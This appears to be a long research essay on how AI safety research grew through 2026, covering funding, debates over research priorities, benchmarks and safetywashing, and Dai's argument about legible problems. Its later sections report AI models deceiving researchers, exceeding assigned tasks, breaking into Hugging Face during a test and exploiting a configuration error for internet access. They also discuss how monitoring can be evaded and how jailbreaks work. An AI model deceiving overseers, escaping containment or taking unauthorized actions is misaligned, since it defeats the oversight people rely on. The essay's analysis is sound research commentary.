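Funding has changed more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and about twice as much in 2025. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, because the organisation wanted to prioritise long-term growth. But in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is now one of the largest funders, though Manifund lists no AI safety grants from it in 2025. Manifund also expects Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that gave $30 million last year, to give $100 million this year.

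Public money has been less steady. When the UK announced the Alignment Project's first grants on 20 February 2026, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was due to open. The project's page now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

The large charitable funders have trouble spending what they have. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, says that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that the money would usually go unspent for another year otherwise. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could look for founders and help them start new organisations, which takes more time per dollar.

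One reader found this puzzling because he could name five existing organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The reply was that some of these groups wanted a wider range of donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for someone to examine their plans. So the shortage depends partly on how selective a funder wants to be. A less selective funder could grow the field faster, though the work might be weaker.

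Most of this money came too late to explain the growth so far. Any effect it has on research should appear at the 2027 and 2028 conferences.

### Causes that arrived together

Visible progress in AI fits the dates best, but it is hard to separate from the other explanations because it influenced each of them. Better models made safety problems easier to demonstrate and led famous scientists to speak out. Coefficient Giving also raised its spending in response to better models, and it expects the AI boom to bring in new donors.

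The field also influenced AI progress. People who worked on alignment contributed a good deal to ChatGPT. They had developed a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Several had also worked on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. *What just happened?* quotes a member of that team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Christiano, who worked on the training method, thinks the method mattered less to ChatGPT's success than many people believe. If it mattered at all, the field was partly responsible for AI progress as well as being affected by it.

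Comparing safety with AI ethics helps somewhat to separate the causes. Chatbots also made bias and other ethical problems easier to see, and gave researchers new systems to test. But in Silva and Oduro's count, ethics papers kept roughly the same share of the total from 2020 to 2025. Ethics should have gained share too if visible progress increased interest in every concern about AI equally, so something more specific seems to have helped safety.

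Safety research could have grown faster than ethics research because of prestige, since the most famous people who began warning about AI in 2023 spoke mainly about extinction and loss of control. Money could also explain it, since the largest private funders chose safety over ethics. Safety researchers may also have had more new questions to study, because only fairly capable models can deceive an overseer or help with a cyberattack, while researchers had already studied bias in much simpler models. Finally, ethics research started from a larger base, and some authors may now describe as safety what they would once have called ethics.

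The roughly 800 papers from 2026 with no visible link to the field would be the best place to look for an answer. A survey could ask their authors when they chose the subject, what they would otherwise have worked on, and whether they had first tried to break a chatbot, heard a respected colleague talk about the risks, or seen a job advertised.

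## Whether the added effort goes to the problems that matter

AI safety has grown quickly, but many of the new researchers may be working on the wrong problems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most of them are. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that the field has filled with people who choose problems that are easy to work on rather than the ones that matter most, and tries to explain how this happened.

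### How easy problems could take over a field

Wentworth argues that it is very hard to tell how much a piece of research improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, but easy to see whether a researcher has produced something. Researchers like to feel they are making progress and funders like results, so both respond to visible output. People who work on very hard problems have little to show for it and tend to give up, burn out or lose their funding, while those who work on easier problems carry on and eventually make up most of the field.

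He illustrates this with two imaginary graduates who have just entered the field through a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue and a person judges which is right. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Both decisions are sensible, but the field has lost the person who understood the harder problem.

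This kind of selection can change a field even if newcomers have no preference for easy problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people a year start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and that each year 80 per cent of those on easy problems stay, compared with 40 per cent of those on hard ones. The number working on easy problems settles at 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250, which is three times the number working on hard ones, 50/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 83.

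Wentworth thinks newcomers also flinch from hard problems when they start out. His example is Carol, who has started reading about ELK. She realises an AI system could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason for her choice, such as that the easier version will still be useful or that future AI systems will solve the harder one. If 90 of the 100 newcomers each year do the same, the numbers in the example settle at 450 and about 17, a ratio of 27 to one.

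Researchers could test the claim about selection by following a group of newcomers and checking whether those on harder problems leave sooner. If they do, longer grants might keep some of them. The claim about flinching is much harder to test because it is a guess about what goes on in other people's minds, and Wentworth treats the reasons they give as rationalisations. He admits that this is unfair to them.

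He says people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc can often see a way into the hard problems, so his remedy is to recruit them and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute for mathematicians would partly test this idea.

Even if Wentworth is right about both selection and flinching, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on, a point he makes himself about selection. He mostly assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones and refers readers to other posts for the arguments.

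### Replies to Wentworth

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, replied that most work in any field is bad, often predictably so, but that a few people do good work anyway. He gave the example of AI itself, where almost none of the papers at the big machine-learning conferences brought general AI any closer, yet the field advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that he worried less about how much bad alignment work there was than about it being the most popular kind. Gao pointed out that many academics had disliked GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, when it came out.

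Gao's example shows that a field can succeed even when its members admire the wrong papers. But AI companies could see for themselves that larger models worked better, and alignment researchers have no comparable way to check their progress.

Another reply is that choosing easier problems is often right. A LessWrong reviewer of the post later described much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting as "correct prioritization by tractability". If a hard problem matters ten times as much as an easy one, but a year's work on it is a hundred times less likely to help, the year is better spent on the easy problem. Alice may have been right to leave ELK, since ARC's contest did not produce a solution either.

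This reply works only if the easy problem matters at all. Wentworth thinks most of the popular research has almost no value for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If he is right, its tractability can't make up for that. So the disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment will be.

Some researchers have recently become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which disagrees with them, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the British research agency ARIA, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress. If they are right, the ordinary experimental work that Wentworth criticises was aimed at roughly the right problems.

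Wentworth blames the field's recruiting problems on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks these clubs mostly bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the skill to see a way into the hard problems. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, but gives no figures.

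Most safety papers at the leading conferences come from people with no visible tie to the field's own organisations and programmes, so student clubs cannot explain most of them. Most of these people probably work in ordinary university departments, where the pressure to produce visible results is at least as strong. This weakens Wentworth's account of recruiting but fits his claim about selection.

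### What the conference papers can show

Wentworth gives no figures for how many people work on easy problems. The best available substitute is the classification in which a language model assigned one subject to each safety paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
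| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
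| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Almost nine in ten papers are on the six largest subjects. In any of these, a student can run an experiment and compare the result with earlier work. Agent foundations and AI welfare offer far fewer opportunities to do this. Wentworth would expect this pattern.

But these counts cover only accepted papers, so they don't show how many people worked on a subject. The table would look the same whether researchers submitted about 108 papers on agent foundations and the conferences accepted a quarter of them, or researchers submitted 540 and reviewers who disliked the subject accepted only one in 20.

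Researchers in some subjects also have good reasons to publish elsewhere or not at all. A philosopher who writes about whether AI systems can suffer will probably send her paper to a philosophy journal. Companies often report dangerous-capability tests in the documents they release with a new model, and someone who finds out how AI could help make a virus may decide not to publish. Because each paper has only one label, a method for catching deceptive models by reading their internal activity might be counted under interpretability rather than deception.

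Whether a subject is neglected depends on how much the problem matters and how much further work on it would achieve. Even a perfect count of researchers would not measure either. Two papers on AI welfare, for example, may be far too few, or about right for conferences on machine learning.

Changes over time within the same conferences are somewhat more informative. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Reviewers' tastes may have changed too, but much of the shift probably came from changes in what researchers wanted to study. Both subjects attracted a lot of work, so they are good cases for checking what it achieved.

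### Thousands of papers on adversarial robustness

In 2013, researchers found they could make an image-recognition network give almost any answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a network recognises with 88 per cent confidence. After a tiny change to the photograph, the network labels it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence.

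This became one of the most legible problems in machine learning. The standard version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

where x is the picture (with its values scaled to lie between 0 and 1), y is the correct label, f is the network and L measures how wrong its answer is. A defence's score is the percentage of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

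Finding a good attack is fairly easy in principle. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and an attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the picture so that the errors increase.

Researchers responded with thousands of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini's list of them had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Many of the defences proposed in these papers did not work. In his talk, Carlini tests one from a leading security conference. The network classified 92 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The paper's own attack should have lowered that accuracy, but when Carlini ran it, accuracy rose to about 100 per cent. He then changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's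 direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

The scores have risen slowly on RobustBench, a leaderboard that has tracked them since 2020 with a standard set of attacks. In the part of the leaderboard that *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces, a model from 2020 scores 65.9 per cent and one from 2021 scores 66.1 per cent. Two models from 2023 reached 70.7 and 71.1 per cent, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent, about eight percentage points above the 2020 model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model as first on RobustBench. An ordinary network gets 99.4 per cent when nobody is attacking it, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *VanillaBench* also found that robust networks were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the most similar undefended networks.

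The remaining gap is smaller than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score only about 90 per cent on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes make a picture no longer match its label. After more than ten years of work, the best networks still score well below that.

Adversarial robustness is a clear example of a problem that was legible but not very tractable. The benchmark let Carlini and others find out which defences failed, and he says he can now judge a new one in two days. But FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that the subject has received significant attention with only modest progress, and recommends more work on alignment methods that can tolerate adversarial vulnerabilities. Carlini similarly advises alignment researchers to avoid problems that require solving adversarial examples first.

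Many researchers have since moved from pictures to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Carlini, argue in *Position* that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. One such problem is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give harmful answers despite its training. Harmful answers have no formal definition, and attackers can type whatever they like. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, so a defence can get a nearly perfect score by filtering answers the way the judge does. People still find better attacks than automatic methods do. Results are also hard to repeat because companies change their models without announcing it.

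If researchers cared only about a clear test of success, they would have kept working on image classifiers. They may have moved to language models because the work's importance was easier to see there. A chatbot that helps someone build a bomb is more obviously dangerous than a classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole. Jobs at AI companies may also have drawn researchers to language models.

Rando and colleagues discuss the reply that the field is finally working on real security problems. They accept that showing how attackers can misuse a real system is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. But for scientific understanding they recommend small, well-defined problems, because they see little hope of solving vague problems if researchers can't solve precise ones. Wentworth might call this streetlighting. Rando and colleagues would answer that without a clear problem, researchers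 can't tell whether they have made progress.

They apply the same point to claims that newer models are harder to attack. These claims may be true of typical attacks, but someone determined to get a harmful answer needs only one attack that works.

### Interpretability and its change of direction

The best-known branch of interpretability is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it. In an influential example from 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a part of an image-recognition network that recognises cars by combining the outputs of parts that recognise windows, car bodies and wheels. Researchers at Anthropic, which Olah later co-founded, then found similar mechanisms in small language models.

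Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability could start quickly. In late 2022 the researcher Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty, and he had also released free software for examining language models. The field had admired founders and many small models that anyone could download, so legibility alone probably doesn't explain its rise in 2023.

Researchers soon had a score to improve as well. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. In 2023 several groups began to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Training an SAE means making this quantity as small as possible:

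‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the network's activity, x̂ is the activity rebuilt from the features, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ controls how strongly training favours having few active features. Researchers could rank SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activity and how few features they needed, and many papers reported improvements in this trade-off.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a better score is not necessarily more useful. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. A simple classifier trained directly on the chatbot's internal activity did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. The team then cut back its work on SAEs.

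In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of direction, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to looking for AI safety problems that its skills could help solve. It now measured progress on tasks that stood in for those problems. Nanda had said a few months earlier that the most ambitious form of the subject was probably dead, but Gao published a defence of the original ambition that December.

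The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about the streetlight effect. For about a year and a half, many people worked on SAEs, partly because the method was easy to start on and its results were easy to compare. But the team gave it up in part because of a test that was also legible and much closer to what the researchers cared about.

Some would say the team has now moved closer to streetlighting, because measurable tasks may leave out the hardest parts of understanding a very capable system. Wentworth does not consider interpretability a clear case of streetlighting. In the discussion of his post, he called about 90 per cent of interpretability work bad, but said it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects.

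### What counted as alignment research

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee and the author of *What just happened?*, thinks that money, prestige and closeness to power affected what people were willing to call alignment research. His main examples are from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. People there could justify almost any project by arguing that it would help alignment more than it would help companies build stronger AI. The future could go in so many ways that they could usually find one in which their project did more good than harm.

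One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT. Some people at OpenAI argued that a model would be more honest if it could look things up on the web, and this was enough to bring several alignment researchers onto the project. Anthropic's first paper presented its work on a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo finds this absurd, because the company was creating the assistant to have something to align. In an earlier post, quoted in *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he also criticizes current efforts to build automated alignment researchers as very similar to ordinary work on making AI more capable.

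Ngo's best evidence about motives is his own case. He writes that the appeal of money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he avoided doubting its leaders while he was there. He has to infer other people's motives from what they did and said, which is less reliable. After seeing further evidence, he retracted one of his examples, a claim that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how AI improves with more computing power.

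In a long reply, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team argues that alignment and capability overlap so much that anyone who studies one carefully will end up asking questions about the other. He also defends starting with simple methods. For example, researchers may want to know whether debate between AI systems produces more honest answers. Unless they first try training a model on people's ratings, they can't tell whether any improvement comes from the debate or just from the ratings. Ngo accepts that researchers have to ask both kinds of question, but thinks they should try to explain surprising results, not just find out which method works.

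They also disagree about legibility. The head of the team thinks that practical uses help separate real insights from illusions, and that Ngo overrates his ability to recognise progress by argument alone. He points out that Ngo praises interpretability, although many of its researchers consider the field unhealthy. Ngo says he mostly means the early work of Olah's group, not the later work on SAEs. Google DeepMind's change of direction fits both views, since Ngo had doubts about SAEs and a practical test revealed their weakness.

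The head of the team has an obvious interest in defending research like his own. But he admits some awkward facts, including that he now publishes less, partly because some of his work makes Anthropic's models more commercially valuable. He also says he would change what he works on if earlier alignment research had done more harm than good, and he asks Ngo for a more careful account of its benefits. Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened without that research.

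A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague argued that researchers get almost no credit for what they choose not to do. In early 2023 his group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but it kept them private and worked on the theory of agents instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding, though its funding has improved in 2026. He also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, became well known for leaving OpenAI in protest. Someone who had refused to join would have attracted much less attention. This supports Ngo's view of the incentives but makes his remedy look harder, because he wants people to give up money and prestige when necessary. Ngo replied that small communities could decide to reward such choices themselves.

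### Relabelling

Researchers can also relabel existing work as safety research, without changing the work itself, when safety is more fashionable or better funded than their original subject.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether the benchmarks that safety researchers use have a related problem. If more capable models automatically get better safety scores, a company can present a larger model it would have trained anyway as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing".

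They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They converted the models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale and added them up, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for 70.8 per cent of that variation. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the reverse of the other.

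| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.78 |
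| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first five benchmarks in the table were at least as closely tied to general capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. More capable models did worse on some of the others, including those for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

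It is hard to guess in advance which benchmarks will have this problem. Calibration, for example, means that a model is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the model always states the confidence c and is right with frequency a, the score is

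(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term measures calibration. A weak model that assigns its answers 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that assigns 99 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, and so looks better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy on a general knowledge test, but only 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

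Warnings from a benchmark's creators do not always prevent misuse. One test of social bias includes questions meant only for comparison, and scores on them have a 0.77 correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a measure of safety.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Researchers who study scalable oversight, for example, may use hard science questions to test whether people who can't answer them alone do better with help from an AI system. This can be a fair test of a method if everyone uses the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that such rules have been weak in the past because researchers are tempted to raise their scores on popular benchmarks by using a stronger model. A property can also be important despite a high correlation, but the correlation suggests that ordinary progress in AI will produce more of it, so safety researchers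 might do more good by working on something else.

The figure of "around half" applies to benchmarks, so it doesn't show that half of all safety research is really about capability. The study left out interpretability and other subjects without well-established benchmarks. It also used models that are now more than two years old, so some of the correlations may have changed. Several of the researchers had helped create benchmarks on the list, but some of these, such as ETHICS, did badly, and others, such as MACHIAVELLI, did well.

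Ren and colleagues suggest three ways in which ordinary AI research comes to count as safety research. Companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their work to appeal to funders. The third involves prestige, because people tend to assume that anything from a well-known safety researcher or team must be about safety. All three are plausible, and the third fits Ngo's account of the AI companies, but Ren and colleagues do not measure how common any of them is.

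Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design it so that this correlation is low. In 2025 Ren and several of the same researchers released MASK, a test of honesty designed to separate it from accuracy. They ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count the model as dishonest only if it contradicts its earlier answer, so a model that is honestly mistaken is not penalized. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, although their scores on TruthfulQA had made them look more truthful.

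## The argument that solving legible problems can do harm

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai argues that solving a problem that everyone understands could make a catastrophe more likely, even if the solution works. This would be worse than research on an unimportant problem, which usually only wastes effort.

The idea came to Dai while he was trying to work out why he was upset that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The news seemed good, since Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to do so. He decided that what he really wanted was more people working on problems that company leaders do not yet understand.

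### The argument and its conclusion

The argument has four steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a powerful AI system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They may well release it while problems they do not understand remain.
3. Solving a problem they understand therefore removes a reason to wait and brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the problems they do not understand, some of which could be catastrophic.

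Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent human extinction and similar disasters, or even makes them more likely. He compares it to making AI more capable, which also brings the release forward. Explaining an obscure problem gives leaders a new reason to delay the release. Dai thinks a successful explanation is almost as good as a solution, and that explaining obscure problems is a better use of time than trying to solve obscure or legible ones. Someone who solved an obscure problem would still have to persuade companies to use the solution, which is hard if they don't see what it is for.

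### An example with dates

As an invented example, suppose companies will be able to build a powerful AI system in year 5. At the present pace, researchers will solve a legible problem in year 10 and an obscure one in year 12. The companies' leaders wait for the legible problem to be solved but don't know about the obscure one, so they release the system in year 10, two years too early.

| What researchers do | Legible problem solved | Obscure problem solved | Release | Years the obscure problem stays open after release |
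|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 10 | 2 |
| Work harder on the legible problem | Year 7 | Year 12 | Year 7 | 5 |
| Work harder on the obscure problem | Year 10 | Year 9 | Year 10 | 0 |
| Explain the obscure problem to leaders | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 |

Working harder on the obscure problem helps here because it produces a solution by the time of the release in year 10. If the solution still took until year 11, the release would come a year too early. If an explanation of the problem convinces the leaders before year 10, they will wait for the solution, however long it takes.

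Solving the legible problem does no harm if something else determines the release date. For example, if the technology will not be ready until year 5, solving the problem in year 2 instead of year 4 does not make the release any earlier. Solving it also does no harm if the leaders ignore unsolved problems. They will then release the system in year 5 regardless, and it is better to have solved at least one problem by then.

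### Whether leaders would wait

One commenter on Dai's post calls the first step "the halt assumption" and doubts it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expects competition to make companies release a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

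Dai replied that the argument could be restricted to problems that would delay a release. He suggested that the most legible such problem for xAI is probably "wokeness". For most companies it would be something like a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity or helps terrorists make biological weapons.

This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also makes it apply to much less research. One commenter thought Carlsmith's job involved the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a release because that document was mediocre, so improving it would not bring the release forward and could make the system safer. If this is right, Dai's argument does not apply to the case that prompted it.

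The value of solving a legible problem also depends on how likely the leaders are to wait. Suppose extra work could solve the legible problem by year 4 instead of year 10, and other researchers will solve the obscure one in year 9. Suppose also that each problem has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is still unsolved at release.

If the leaders would wait, the extra work moves the release from year 10, when both problems are solved, to year 5, when the obscure one is still open. The risk rises from 0 to 30 per cent. If the leaders would release the system in year 5 regardless, the extra work lowers the risk from 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²) to 30 per cent. Let q be the probability that they would not wait. The extra work reduces the overall risk if

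0.21q > 0.30(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 0.59. With these numbers, a researcher who thinks it more than 59 per cent likely that leaders will go ahead anyway should work on the legible problem.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Several companies have adopted policies that resemble Dai's first step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

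In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have passed that level. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

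According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training runs continued.

During the pause, OpenAI mostly worked on security and monitoring. It isolated programs that run code written by models, and disconnected more of its research systems from the internet. It also installed detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems for investigation. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

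OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. The model was on the market by 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI did not claim that a model could never escape.

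OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". By late November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

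These events support a weaker version of Dai's first step. Problems that OpenAI's leaders understood delayed its work, but each pause lasted about two weeks. The underlying problem is that capable agents sometimes do things nobody authorised, and the leaders resumed work once they thought they could contain it, without waiting for a solution.

The pauses also give some support to the claim that safety work brings releases forward. OpenAI says that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's argument is close to what Dai fears, because the company used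 its safety work as a reason to carry on.

But either company might have carried on with worse safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies might find it hard to agree. Anthropic did pause its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after three incidents, then resumed most of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

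The break-in at Hugging Face is also a problem for the timing in Dai's argument, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. One commenter on Dai's post had already pointed out that a catastrophe could begin in testing or training. If so, a later release provides less extra time than Dai assumes, unless the company also delays training.

### Models released with known problems

OpenAI still launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week its second pause began. It had also released GPT-6 Astra while knowing of a weakness in its monitoring, which relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged in August that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

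Jailbreaks are an older example. Company leaders have known about them since the first chatbots, and no company has solved the problem, but all have kept releasing models. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that research on such a problem could even encourage caution by showing that every defence fails. The thousands of papers on adversarial robustness include many failed defences, but there is little sign that they delayed any releases.

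Dai's second step, that leaders overlook what they do not understand, is harder to test because nobody can list the problems that everyone has missed. An episode from April 2025 is close to such a case. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but it gave more weight to good results from formal evaluations and a trial with users. It had no test for flattery. Unlike the release of this update, the mistakes that concern Dai may be impossible to reverse.

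Some signs suggest that leaders can respond to dangers they cannot specify. Pachocki has called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, and OpenAI says it will work towards international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risks.

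A safety case, in which a company has to give positive reasons to think a system is safe, could in principle reduce the danger Dai describes. A company that only checks a list of known problems can ignore anything missing from the list. A reviewer can reject a safety case without being able to name the problem. In practice, reviewers may still approve a case if they can't find a specific fault in it.

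### Problems that are partly legible

Under Dai's simple division of problems into legible and illegible ones, direct work on an illegible problem is valuable, but it may become harmful as soon as someone makes the problem legible, if other illegible problems remain. Dai says that researchers should then be ready to change direction instead of continuing out of momentum. However, researchers who move far from their earlier work tend to have much less impact.

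A commenter replied that the change need not be so sudden. If a problem is partly legible, trying to solve it may be a good way to make it clearer. The models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets could help in this way, because they give a company leader a concrete example of a model that falsely denies having information.

Some problems are obvious to one group of experts but not to another. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their work and decisions, even though no system seizes power. Some safety researchers find this danger obvious, while others think solving alignment would eliminate it. It is unclear whether leaders who hear both views understand the problem in the sense that Dai's argument requires.

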